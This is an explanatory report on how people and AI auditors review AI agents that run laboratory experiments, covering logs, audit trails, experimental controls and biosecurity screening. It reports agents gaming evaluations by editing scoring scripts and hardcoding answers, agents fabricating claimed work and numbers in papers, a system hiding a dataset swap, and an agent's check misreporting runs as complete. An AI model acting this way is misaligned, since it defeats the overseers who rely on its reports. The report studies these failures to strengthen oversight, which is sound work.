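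Testing reviewers and telling them how they did may improve their checking as well as measure it. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks. The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second. More of their checks addressed something that could be wrong, and they understood the results of their checks better, though they didn't check more often. Some of the improvement may have come from practice. Their confidence hardly changed, so testing reviewers is a better measure of their checking than their own sense of how careful they were.

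### Can a second agent review the first?

Anthropic's classifier is already an example of one AI model checking another, and it did far better than the human testers. It missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those 116. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

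Recognising a destructive command is a narrow job, however. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that agents have more difficulty reviewing whether a whole piece of work is safe. In their study, one agent or a team of nine wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

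With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the team's software caught a 59 percentage point smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's software did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the other two models.

The researchers then required each of the eight coding agents to get its part approved before finishing, either by its own dedicated reviewer, by another coder or by the managing agent. In further versions, the researchers also told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap.

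Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, which resembles the nurses' social loafing. Agents in a team tended to treat a problem outside their own part as somebody else's. They were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it when they did. On average across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after statistical adjustment for these three behaviours. The explanation held up less well on a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models.

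Giving one agent responsibility for the whole worked best. The manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work and named one coder as safety lead with the power to change any file. In the sepsis task, this combination brought the teams back to the level of a single agent. In the news task, it did so for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

A laboratory agent that approves one pipetting script at a time would be in the same position as the reviewers that failed. It would probably do better if it could see the whole experiment, including the objective, the limits and a simulation of the full run. But a laboratory shouldn't give it all of the safety lead's powers, because an agent that can change any file can also change a limit. It would be safer to let the agent only hold a run and call a person, though nobody has tested whether that is enough.

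The sepsis study is a limited guide to laboratories because it measured how agents traded safety against cost, not how many planted faults they caught, and because every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model. At Brookhaven, a team of Claude agents together caught most of the known errors.

A second agent can also miss the same errors as the first. At Genentech, Claude mistook bubbles for a software fault, and another copy of Claude reading the same error log might well have agreed. Using a different model may help, since the AI reviewers in Litvak's test missed partly different errors. Giving the reviewing agent different evidence could help more. With a camera pointed at the well, it might have seen the bubbles.

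## What a later reviewer can learn from the record

People miss many errors when they review an agent's work as it happens, so the case for complete records depends on somebody finding those errors later. A later reviewer has more time than a person answering an approval request and knows how the run ended, but can only work with what the laboratory saved.

### What logs add to a finished paper

The most direct test of this comes from computing. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two AI systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up without human help. For each of four faults, they collected 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. An AI auditor running on Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each project as faulty or not, using either the finished paper alone or the paper together with the logs and code.

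| Fault | Caught: paper only | Caught: with logs and code | False alarms: paper only | False alarms: with logs and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing unsuitable or easy test datasets | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Letting test data into the training | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Reporting misleading measures | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Reporting only the variant that did best on the test data | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
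| All four | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

With only the paper, the auditor flagged sound projects almost as often as faulty ones, so it was close to guessing. It did much better when it also had the logs and code. In one of the runs that Luo and colleagues examined, the research system had made up a synthetic dataset instead of using the one supplied. The log included its reason, which was to speed up prototyping, but the paper never mentioned the swap.

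A laboratory should probably expect less from its logs than this test suggests. Luo and colleagues planted some of the faults by editing the code and then edited the logs to match, so the evidence was always there to find. In machine learning, the code and logs also contain nearly the whole experiment, whereas Genentech's log would have included Claude's errors and retries but not the foam in the well. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model by now, though, and a current one might catch more. The test included no human reviewers, so it can't show how well they would have done.

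### Events that never reached the log

Kalinin, Slautin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond FAIR Data*, tried to reconstruct three years of work on an atomic force microscope from its users' saved files. They divided the 118,298 records, which covered about 1,800 hours of measurement, into 1,223 sessions, starting a new session after any gap of more than an hour.

The measurements saved by a microscope's software revealed a lot about what its users did. For instance, after moving to a new spot, a user nearly always took a detailed measurement at a point rather than another image. But the software had saved only measurements, so unsaved adjustments and failed operations were mostly missing from the record.

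Some of the gaps would make it hard to establish responsibility. Half of the measuring time fell outside 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., but the files didn't record whether a person, a script or an agent was in control. Kalinin and colleagues had to infer this from the timing, assuming that machines work at a more regular pace than people. The files also didn't record tip changes. Depending on how large a jump in the calibration values counted as a change, the archive contained 360 or 489 separate periods of tip use.

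Only about a fifth of the records could be matched to a material, and only because someone had put the material's name in a folder title. Staff couldn't use the rest to trace a contaminated batch.

These were ordinary instrument files that nobody had designed as an audit trail, so a purpose-built log would do better. Such a log can still have gaps where one system hands work to another. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant that keeps its notebook as a chain of fingerprints. When the assistant passes work to a specialist agent, it reconstructs the work afterwards from the specialist's own record instead of monitoring it live. It fingerprints the files when it collects them, which may be some time after the specialist wrote them, so the chain can't reveal a change made in between.

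A full log of an agent's session can hold the prompts, the model's reasoning and every tool call with its result, but *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that this doesn't yet show the outcome. The log stops when the session does, which in a laboratory may be many hours before the plate comes out of the incubator.

### Actions without reasons

Kalinin and colleagues could learn much more about what users did than why. In the sessions that looked manual, they counted how often users imaged the same spot again with different settings. These retries made up 19 percent of the measurements and took 32 percent of the measuring time, more than any other kind of step. Each retry suggests that the user found an image unsatisfactory, but the files don't show what was wrong with it. After about a third of the retries, the user gave up and moved elsewhere.

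A later reviewer needs to know why a measurement was repeated to tell good practice from bad. The same two files would be left by a sensible repeat after finding a dirty tip and by a repeat made because the answer was unwelcome, which is a form of cherry-picking.

In interviews for *Atlas* (2026), one researcher who delegates work to agents described points where the agent could have gone five different ways and chose one as a matter of taste without saying so. All the participants delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant to their research question.

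Kalinin and colleagues propose that an AI-controlled instrument record the goal, the evidence, the options considered, the uncertainty, the choice, any human override and the outcome for each decision. People would explain only their larger choices, such as why they introduced a new type of measurement or stopped the experiment.

The Brookhaven X-ray experiments suggest that a later reviewer can trace decisions to the code changes that followed, because people and agents there made their decisions in writing. The system saved the old and new text whenever an agent used its editing tools. According to *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, the audit linked 226 of the scientist's decisions to the code changes that carried them out. In one case, the scientist remarked on an extra peak in a plot. A reader can follow that remark to the agent's first script, which missed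 the peak, then to a second script that found it, and then to the map that used it.

A written reason can still be wrong, as Claude's would have been about the bubbles at Genentech.

### When the account doesn't match the events

Agents' reports of their own work are often inaccurate, even when the agents are told that somebody will check. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents 15 open research problems, nearly all from scientists at US national laboratories. Each agent had to run the computing experiments, write a paper, and submit it with the code and logs. The instructions required every number in the paper to trace back to a log entry.

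An AI judge running on GPT-6-Astra compared the papers with the files, and 114 of the 135 submissions failed its integrity check. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match the code, in 85 reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had never done. Many submissions had several of these faults. The standard was strict, since a single failed item failed the whole submission. Eleven of GPT-6-Astra's 15 papers passed, while six of the nine agents had no papers that passed.

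The logs made these mismatches visible, which is a strong reason to keep them. But 128 of the 135 submissions also lacked adequate files or records that Lee and colleagues had explicitly requested, such as a dated plan written before the tests or a list of everything the agent had tried. A laboratory that relies on an agent to keep its own records should expect similar gaps.

A log can also be misleading when every entry is true. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants of a method at two settings each, but its launch script included them at only one setting. It then wrote a program to check that all the runs had finished, using the list of runs in the launch script. The program reported 41 out of 41 complete, although four planned runs had never started. A reviewer has to compare the log with the original plan to find the missing runs, just as a reviewer in Toronto would need the original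 approval card to notice that the injection limit had changed.

Records can also make an agent's instruction look like a person's. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent software OpenClaw, explains that when one agent starts another and gives it a task, the task can appear in the second agent's transcript as a message from the user. An investigator who read only this transcript might conclude that a person had ordered the action. The study recommends establishing what happened and when before trying to explain why. It also treats a tool call that appears in the system's logs but not in the transcript as a possible sign of tampering.

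Software can check some of this, but one check won't catch everything. *XScientist* (2026) tested several integrity checks by introducing faults into research records, using 20 copies for each fault. Checking the fingerprints of a result's code and score missed links between steps that ran in a circle or led nowhere. A check of the links caught these faults, but a laboratory would still need the fingerprints to detect altered code.

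### The volume of reading

Reading the 4,794 Brookhaven messages at 30 seconds each would take 40 hours, nearly as long as the experiments. The microscope archive would take almost 1,000 hours at the same pace, or about six months of full-time work. Few laboratories will pay for that, so no one will ever read most entries in a complete record.

Grouping log entries gives a reviewer less to check. Kalinin and colleagues grouped the 671 events in one of the microscope sessions into 215 cycles of measuring, changing something and measuring again, all under a single fixed procedure. A reviewer could study the procedure once and then look for cycles that departed from it. Grouping saves less effort when an agent keeps changing its approach, because the reviewer has to assess each change as a new decision.

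Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) write in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* that researchers have started to develop methods for log analysis but still lack a standard approach. *K-Dense BYOK* cites a survey that found no shared scheme for what an agent's record should contain.

### Giving the job to another agent

An AI auditor is fast enough to read the whole record. In *Into the Unknown*, the agents took 1,943 hours to produce their submissions, and the evaluation took 63 hours, or about 28 minutes per submission.

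In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve published machine-learning models for scientific tasks, such as forecasting how much carbon forests hold. In a pilot, the agents could score their own work, and they gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks. Their methods included testing on a favourable part of the data, changing the scoring script and writing the answers directly into the program. The researchers then turned to automated auditing.

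For the main study, Zhong and colleagues cleaned up the tasks and moved the test data to a separate environment that the working agent couldn't reach. A second agent scored the finished model there. A third agent then read the full session logs, checked anything suspicious against the code, and labelled each run "clean" or "compromised". It flagged none of the runs.

As a test of the auditors, models from three companies each re-audited the same 40 runs, and all 120 verdicts were "clean". The same three models caught all five known cases of gaming from the pilot. People reviewed the reports on those cases and 15 reports on clean runs, and agreed with every verdict.

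This is encouraging, but five catches out of five are compatible with a true catch rate as low as 48 percent, and having three auditors examine the same five cases doesn't increase the number of cases. The cases were also fairly blatant. The 120 matching verdicts could mean that the runs were honest or that all three models missed the same subtle problem. A person who checks a "clean" verdict by reading the auditor's report won't find what the auditor missed there.

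The evidence also had a gap, because the instructions required each working agent to copy its own session log into the folder that the auditor would read. Nothing suggests that an agent altered its log, but a laboratory should have separate software make the copy.

Separating the agent from the test data may have mattered more than the audit, because an agent that can't reach the test data can't tune its model to them, whether or not anyone reads the log. Zhong and colleagues introduced both safeguards together, so we can't tell from the study which mattered more.

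The judge in *Into the Unknown* faced a more demanding comparison with people. Scientists read AI-written follow-ups to their own papers without knowing which agent had produced them, and Lee and colleagues compared their comments with the judge's verdicts:

- On whether a paper had achieved its goal, the judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' comments.
- The scientists listed 133 major weaknesses. The judge's questions covered 94 percent of them, and on those it agreed with the scientists 83 percent of the time.
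- On scientific quality and impact, the questions covered 75 percent of 73 criticisms, and the judge agreed on 64 percent of those.

The judge was therefore reliable on narrow questions that a scientist had written beforehand, and much less reliable on the quality of the science. However, the scientists reviewed the papers, and none of the questions required them to trace numbers back to the logs, so the comparison doesn't directly test the finding that 114 submissions failed on integrity. GPT-6-Astra also judged its own submissions as well as the others, which may have helped its score.

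Repeating an audit can change the result. When GPT-6-Astra graded 52 submissions four times each, it gave the same overall grade every time for 45 of them. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for only 30, although it was slightly more consistent on individual questions. Because a single failed question can fail a submission, one changed answer may reverse the overall grade. Lee and colleagues used the majority of four judgments, which is a sensible precaution for any laboratory that would act on an audit's result.

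A person still has to check the auditor's findings. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a follow-up study of the same 135 submissions, explains that the judge justified each answer in writing and pointed to the evidence. A person can therefore check an accusation in minutes without reading the whole log. At Brookhaven, a human rater also checked a sample of the audit's findings and confirmed most of them.

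False alarms could still take up much of the time saved. Suppose a laboratory audits 1,000 runs, 50 of them faulty, with an auditor as accurate as Luo and colleagues' was when given logs and code. It would catch about 39 of the faulty runs and wrongly flag 285 sound ones. A person would have to check 324 flagged runs, of which roughly one in eight would be faulty, and the auditor would miss 11 faulty runs. To learn about those 11, the laboratory would have to read a random sample of the unflagged runs in full, or plant known faults and count how many the auditor finds.

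### Finding an error, explaining it and preventing the harm

Finding an error in a record doesn't necessarily reveal its cause. In the microscope archive, Kalinin and colleagues found that the tip worked in several distinct states, each with its own vibration frequency. These states accounted for most of the apparent relationship between frequency and temperature. Within each state, temperature explained at most 6 percent of the variation in frequency. A reviewer investigating a run of bad images who looked only at the overall plot of frequency against temperature could have mistaken temperature for the cause.

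Often a record can only suggest a cause, which somebody then has to test. Kalinin and colleagues describe how researchers went through the records of 8,470 robotic crystal-growing experiments and noticed that humidity affected the results. They suspected traces of water and ran another 1,296 experiments to check. The case shows why records are worth keeping, but the researchers also needed a material they could make again.

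Whether a record prevents any harm depends on when somebody reads it. GPT-5's unit error at Ginkgo, which left every well with only glucose and ribose, was visible in the plate file before the robots moved:

| When a reviewer reads the plate file | What they can still save |
| --- | --- |
| Before the robots dispense anything | The reagents, the plate, the machine time and later plates |
| During the 20-hour incubation | The remaining incubation time and later plates |
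| After the yields arrive | Later plates that would have used the same code |

Even the last row was useful, because Ginkgo could make another plate. If the wells had held the only sample of a patient's tumour, a reviewer who read the file after dispensing could have found and explained the error but not recovered the sample. The Brookhaven team notes that X-ray measurements can also permanently change a sample. If the team had found the wrong grid spacing only in an audit after the session, it would have needed more beamline time to repeat the work.

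Old records might help prevent future failures if they contained warning signs. Kalinin and colleagues examined 131 aborted operations and found that users adjusted the settings less often as the abort approached. But people usually make most of their adjustments early in a session, so the rate would fall anyway. The researchers would need to compare these sessions with ones that ended normally before anyone could rely on the pattern.

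A laboratory could also have the auditor read each entry as it arrives and pause the run when something looks wrong. That might save the sample, but the auditor would then be working as an approval gate, and its false alarms would stop experiments rather than only give a reviewer more to read. At the 30 percent false-alarm rate that Luo and colleagues measured, it would interrupt nearly one in three runs that had nothing wrong with them.

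## Errors and hazards that approved actions can still contain

An experiment can be worthless or dangerous even if a person approved the agent's request, the request stayed within every limit and the log recorded it accurately. Most existing safeguards deal with the action itself. According to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab*, for instance, the schema at Ginkgo was meant to ensure that designs were "properly specified", but a plate containing only sugar can meet that requirement. The trapped-ion filter at Duke is similarly narrow in scope. The agent's rerun at Carnegie Mellon was harmless to the equipment.

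People notice some bad designs. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that when GPT-5 was given new reagents, it tried to fit in as many as it could and set the amount of water below zero. Ginkgo's technicians saw the problem and ran the experiments anyway. A negative volume is easy to spot, and one line of code could reject it. Most invalid experiments are harder to recognise because every number in them is possible.

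### Evaporation at the edge of the plate

Tetsuwan Scientific, a partner in the Model Hardware Standard preview, ran a campaign to predict how precisely a robot pipettes. Its robots made 9,143 dispenses, covering 300 types of transfer and 1,508 measured conditions. According to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, which summarises the company's report, about a third of the variation came from evaporation at the edges of the plates, not from pipetting.

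Wells at the edge of a plate tend to lose water faster than those in the middle, and a slightly dried well can look like one that received the wrong amount. If "variation" here means variance, the square of the standard deviation, removing the third due to evaporation leaves two thirds. The measured standard deviation was then √(3/2), or about 1.22, times what it would have been without evaporation, so the robots looked roughly 22 percent less precise than they were.

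An approval step would not have caught the evaporation from edge wells, because each dispense was an ordinary command with an ordinary volume. An accurate log would have recorded the right amount leaving the pipette. More repeats would not have helped much either, because Tetsuwan already had about six dispenses per condition and an edge well dries out just as fast on every repeat.

The company changed the design of the experiment instead:

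- It used blanks, which measure the background signal so that analysts can subtract it.
- It filled every well to the same volume beforehand, so that a small dispense no longer sat alone in an almost empty well.
- It excluded readings that bubbles had spoiled.
- It randomised the order of dispensing, so that the wells standing open longest didn't all belong to one type of transfer.

Randomising spreads the effect of evaporation across all the transfers, so nobody mistakes it for a property of one of them, but the evaporation still happens. Tetsuwan says most of the project's effort went into designing the experimental loop rather than the prediction model.

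A scientist who has worked with these plates could have warned about evaporation before the first run. But the effect is well known and its size surprised Tetsuwan's team, so an expert reviewer might have considered evaporation and still approved the design. A test plate would be more reliable. Staff would put the same amount of liquid in every well, leave the plate out for as long as a normal run takes, and compare the edge wells with the middle ones. Software could make the comparison and hold the campaign if the difference were too large.

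The corrected campaign produced a model that predicted precision about 12 percent better than the manufacturer's datasheet. That is some evidence the corrections worked, though Tetsuwan's result doesn't show how well the model would have predicted precision without them.

The published statistics also contain a discrepancy. Tetsuwan reports that its model beat the datasheet in 33 of 45 test sessions, with a p-value (the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the two were equally good) of about 0.003. Anthropic reports 31 of 45 and 0.001. As the essay points out, 33 wins gives roughly Tetsuwan's p-value, but 31 would give about 0.016, so Anthropic's two numbers are inconsistent. The model looks better than the datasheet either way, but whoever cleared the announcement missed an error that a reviewer could have found in a minute by redoing the calculation.

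### A false hit in a protein screen

Controls can expose errors that nobody predicted. Google's laboratory agents work through a framework called VERID, which keeps a constantly updated software model of the bench, known as a digital twin. In *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, a report for China's Science and Technology Daily, Zhang Mengran (2026) writes that VERID tracks the position of the robotic arm, the liquid in each well, the reagents and the remaining pipette tips. Before a run, it checks that no tip will crash, no pipette will draw from an empty well and the containers match the plan. It also records video and logs the robot's movements.

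In a screen involving myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle, the system at one point concluded that it had found a better molecule, but controls showed that the molecule didn't really recognise its target. The system changed its design rules, and the next round went better.

A typical control for this kind of screen is a well that contains everything except the target protein. If the signal is just as strong there, the molecule must be sticking to something else. Whoever reads the result can therefore recognize a false signal without knowing its cause. A plate without such wells could still pass all of VERID's checks on collisions and volumes.

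Google Research wants its agents to improve their search strategy from one round to the next, so an undetected false hit would affect the next round's designs. To catch it in time, the control has to be on the same plate as the candidate. Software can enforce this by rejecting any plate that lacks controls, as Ginkgo's schema did.

The myoglobin case is a single success, and Zhang doesn't report how many false hits got through in other rounds. A control tests only the alternative explanation it was designed for. If Tetsuwan had put all its blanks in the middle of the plate, they couldn't have revealed a problem at the edges. Google calls the system a research prototype, and its scientists still review the sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robots.

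### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

The dispute over the A-Lab's 2023 paper in *Nature* remains the best-known case in which robots did their work but the laboratory drew a doubtful conclusion from it. The robots mixed and heated powders to make compounds that computers had predicted. An instrument recorded each product's X-ray diffraction pattern, which depends on how its atoms are arranged, and software used the pattern to identify the powder. The paper reported 41 new compounds in just over two weeks. Its authors put the laboratory's efficiency at 50 to 100 times a human's, according to an opinion piece in *Chemistry World*.

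Outside chemists objected mainly to how the products were identified. Similar crystal structures give similar patterns, and the critics considered the automated analysis too poor to tell them apart. They also argued that the predictions put each element in its own place in the crystal, whereas different elements often share places in real powders. A product whose elements share places may be a compound chemists already know.

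An A-Lab author acknowledged in reply that people would have characterised the products better, but added that the laboratory was never meant to replace the discovery process with AI agents and said, "A human in the loop is still required."

That is a reasonable description of the A-Lab's purpose, but it leaves open where in the loop the human should be. The laboratory needed a crystallographer to check each diffraction pattern before anyone claimed a new material. At 41 compounds in just over two weeks, the crystallographer would have examined about three patterns a day, which is far less work than approving the robots' movements.

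The outside chemists found the problems in the published data without visiting the laboratory, which is decent evidence that such a review can work. But they were experts scrutinising a famous paper, and a colleague reviewing data every afternoon would probably catch less. If other groups intend to build on a compound, a second laboratory should make it again and measure it independently. This costs much more, but it is the only one of these checks that would also reveal a mislabelled ingredient.

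The *Chemistry World* piece raises another problem that no log would reveal. Automated campaigns favour chemistry that is easy to automate. A robot may find the best recipe among those it can make, while a better one needs a step that only a person can do. The scientist who sets the scope of the campaign is the only reviewer placed to notice this, and has to do so before it starts. (The author works in the statistical design of experiments and recommends a software company's webinars on it, so has some interest in keeping scientists involved.)

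### Right formula, wrong molecule

Newer agents make similar mistakes when they interpret data. *Crucible* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, sorts 9,587 failed answers from 14 models by type. In the analysis tasks, the most common error was finding the correct molecular formula but choosing the wrong isomer. Isomers contain the same atoms in different arrangements, so they weigh the same but can behave very differently. In tasks about making a molecule, the most common error was proposing reaction conditions that didn't match the reference answer.

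Some of these failures are less serious than the total suggests, because *Crucible* counts anything below full marks as a failure, including valid syntheses that differ from the one in a patent. But a wrong isomer is a real error, and an automatic check on the instrument's settings would not catch it. The Toronto chemists dealt with this risk by synthesising a reference sample of the product and comparing the two. That check belongs after the measurement and before anyone relies on the identification. It worked for their one compound, but making a reference for every result would be slow.

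Agents also stop too soon. In *ChemDeduce* (2026), they had to identify an unknown chemical by requesting simulated experiments. On average across eight models, 42.5 percent of the wrong identifications were premature conclusions, and 37.3 percent contradicted evidence the agent already had. The agents didn't know the exact round limit, so they weren't rushing to meet a known deadline.

The stronger models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, failed mostly by concluding too early, while weaker ones more often misread the evidence. Better models may therefore make fewer errors overall but still conclude too early. This error is also hard for a reviewer to spot, because every statement in the answer can be true even though nobody ran an experiment that was needed to support it.

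A laboratory could decide before the campaign what evidence an agent must have before it reports a result, such as agreement between two different methods. QuEra's laser program, for example, already requires a comparison with an absolute wavelength reference. A chemist would have to write an equivalent rule for each type of identification.

Simulations need similar care. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) tests agents on PHREEQC, a program that calculates chemical reactions in water. A common failure with GPT-5.2 was that the agent ran the program successfully, then read the wrong field or the wrong point in time from the output. In many cases, the agent had already set up the problem incorrectly. For some questions about reaction rates, it made up a nonsensical rate law, which PHREEQC then used in its calculations.

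This weakens the case for letting an agent prove that its own plan is safe by simulating it, because the simulator may correctly solve the wrong problem. The Duke physicists avoided this error because their software, not the agent, controls how the simulation runs. In other systems, a domain scientist would need to check the simulation's assumptions, preferably on a case with a known answer.

### How one wrong value spreads

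A small error can steer everything an agent does afterwards. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026) describes a chemistry agent that was checking whether a molecule had a known hepatobiliary side effect (one affecting the liver, gallbladder or bile ducts). The agent made a small mistake and kept going. Mukherjee worries that a wrong answer can become the basis for the next decision, influencing which tools an agent calls and what evidence it uses. In a drug project, an agent could drop a good candidate this way, or order a week of experiments on a bad one. Each order would look sensible to an approver who assumed that the side-effect lookup was right.

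Two recent experiments planted such errors to see how agents would respond. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), researchers changed one input in an agent's first tool call to a wrong value in a valid format, which a schema check would accept. The share of runs that ended in an error rose from 52.4 to 74.5 percent. The agents were evidently unreliable even without the change, but the researchers ran each task both ways, so they could isolate its effect.

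In 286 pairs of runs, the agent failed only when the researchers had altered the input. In 157 of these, it never repeated the call with the right value. The agent had sent the right value in 152 of the 157, so the only error was the one the researchers had planted. Software could catch this kind of fault by checking, right after the call, that the tool used the value the agent sent. This check wouldn't help if the agent had chosen the wrong value.

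The second experiment, in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), put faults into the results that agents got back:

| Planted fault | What the agents did |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong value from a chemistry lookup | Used it in 681 of 702 cases, and repeated the lookup after 2 of 718 faults |
| Wrong molecule from a search | Used it in 10 to 21 percent of cases, for the four models that searched regularly |
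| Wrong result in an arithmetic task | Three models repeated the calculation after 41 to 70 percent of faults |

(The counts of values used cover only cases where the log settled the question.)

The agents did check some things. A model can roughly estimate a sum and can often detect that a molecule isn't the one it was looking for, but it has no similar expectation for a molecule's energy. The study treats the lack of checking there as a structural limit rather than a lapse. If that is right, telling an agent to "verify all values" won't achieve much unless it also has something to verify them against.

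A second source would provide that. When a value could eliminate or promote a drug candidate, software could query another database during the lookup and call a toxicologist if the two disagreed. Neither experiment tested this remedy, and it would fail if both databases had copied the same mistake.

Agents can also miss later signs that an early value was wrong. *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) includes a case in which a conventional agent predicted the wrong product for a reaction. When later tool calls behaved inconsistently, the agent retried similar queries about the same product and based its final answer on it, much as Claude kept retrying in the foamy well at Genentech. An agent built on a diffusion model, which can revise a whole draft rather than write strictly from left to right, corrected the product before continuing. The researchers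 who made the comparison are proposing the diffusion design, so the case is more useful for showing how an error persists than for judging which agent is better. Human reviewers can use the same clue. When several steps in a row behave strangely, it is worth checking the first value they share.

### What a chemical-safety review covers

An invalid result wastes money or misleads people, but a hazardous experiment can injure someone even when every machine works as intended. Operational checks mostly cover whether the equipment can carry out a plan, while a chemical-safety review covers what the substances will do and who could be exposed to them.

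| Step in the plan | Operational check | Chemical-safety review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add a second liquid | The volume fits and the tip can reach | Whether the mixture gives off gas or heat |
| Make a larger batch | A larger vessel is free | Whether heat can still escape fast enough |
| Empty a vessel into waste | The waste container has room | Whether the contents are safe with what is already in it |
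| Leave a reaction overnight | The instrument has no other booking | What happens if cooling or ventilation fails |

A limit on each command can miss the hazards of a larger batch. Going from 20 microlitres to 20 millilitres increases the volume a thousandfold, but in a vessel of the same shape the surface area grows only a hundredfold, so each millilitre has a tenth as much surface through which to lose heat. A reaction that barely warms a small well could boil in a flask, even if the agent keeps the same proportions and uses no forbidden reagent.

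Hazards also depend on which reagents are combined, and there are too many combinations to list by hand. A laboratory with 100 reagents has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three, without counting differences in amount, temperature or order of mixing. An automated hazard screen can block combinations known to be dangerous, but a safety officer or an experienced chemist has to judge the unfamiliar ones.

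The natural time for this review is before anyone approves the campaign limits, and again whenever somebody adds a reagent. Ginkgo, for example, added reagents to its list partway through the GPT-5 campaign, based on the model's suggestions. In Toronto, the chemists who checked the design were responsible for this review because the software didn't assess chemical hazards.

Automated screening dates back at least to ChemCrow, which had rules against controlled chemicals and dangerous reactions from the start. Good evidence is lacking on how many dangerous plans such a screen would stop. *Safe-SDL* cites benchmarks in which language models failed to recognise laboratory hazards, which is a reason not to rely on a model alone. A high score on a newer benchmark would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that a model has accurate information about what is in a particular waste container or whether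 the extraction fan is working.

The limits in a device's driver can keep a heater below its maximum temperature, but they can't ensure that a temperature within that limit is safe unless the driver has information about what is in the flask. Anthropic is still working on safety. It plans to use the preview of its hardware standard to build more safety evaluations with its partners, and it is developing a "physical safety roadmap" to strengthen its protections against misuse.

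### AutoDNA and biosecurity

In biology, an approved action can also serve a harmful purpose. A machine makes the same movements to copy a harmful piece of DNA as a harmless one, so checking the movements can't show which it is copying. Biosecurity, the prevention of deliberate misuse of biology, depends on knowing what somebody is making and why.

The question became a practical one in November 2026 with AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments. The agents plan the work and coordinate the instruments. In the demonstrations, they optimised DNA synthesis, and stored a digital message in DNA and recovered it by sequencing. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) summarises the *Nature* paper on AutoDNA and the reactions to it.

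AutoDNA runs each piece of generated instrument code in a simulation before executing it. This might catch an agent trying to measure a sample before loading it. The simulation isn't designed to check whether the laboratory should be doing the experiment.

Turner reports that the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks told *Nature*'s news team that people need to stay involved, and worried that whoever sets up a run on AutoDNA can't follow it afterwards. Haibo Chen, one of the paper's authors, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit steps for human authorisation and the ability to monitor and pause experiments in progress.

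Chen concedes a good deal by describing pausing and authorisation as additional guardrails, but this answer only partly deals with the risk of misuse. Pausing helps if someone who understands what the experiment is for is watching. An authorisation step helps if the approver sees the purpose and the biological material, not just a list of transfers that has passed simulation. Neither helps if the approver is also the person who wants to misuse the work.

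James Zou writes in a commentary published with the paper that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity." He argues for screening proposed experiments before anyone conducts them. Turner agrees, and would add access controls and good records of who authorised the work.

The present danger from AutoDNA shouldn't be overstated, because people built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, restocked supplies, fixed a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations also involved only DNA and related molecules, not cells or animals. As Turner notes, the paper doesn't establish that novices could do dangerous biology with the system, or measure how much it would help them.

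The longer-term argument is still strong. Laboratory skill has been an informal barrier to misuse, because someone with bad intentions usually needed years of practice or a skilled colleague. An automated laboratory supplies part of that skill to whoever sends the request. This also opens useful research to more people, so a laboratory can't remove the risk by making the system harder to use without losing some of that benefit.

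### Who should screen a proposal

A biosecurity screen has to cover the whole proposal, including the biological material, the purpose and the person asking. An automated screen could run first, with a biosafety officer deciding the cases it flags. The officer should be independent of the research group, because a scientist who wants the result is a poor judge of whether to forbid the work.

Even a fairly inaccurate screen could be practical here. Suppose a shared laboratory receives 10,000 proposals a year, one of which is dangerous, and the screen wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. At 15 minutes each, the officer would spend about 50 hours a year reviewing roughly 200 harmless proposals. That is manageable because the officer reviews whole proposals instead of single commands. False alarms are therefore a smaller worry than the chance that the screen misses the dangerous proposal.

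Some work may be unsuitable for agents even if it passes screening. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* proposes introducing autonomy in stages, with people governing the high-consequence decisions, and discusses where laboratories should be cautious or defer automation. For the most dangerous materials, keeping the equipment disconnected from the agent is a simpler safeguard than screening. The Duke physicists similarly left their atom oven on a separate power supply.

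Nobody seems to have shown yet how well screening works in this kind of laboratory. Turner wants evaluations to cover what users can do with the complete system, including whether the screening detects and correctly classifies prohibited experiments before they run. These evaluations need to use agents that can take actions, because a model that refuses a request in a chat window may behave differently once it has tools.

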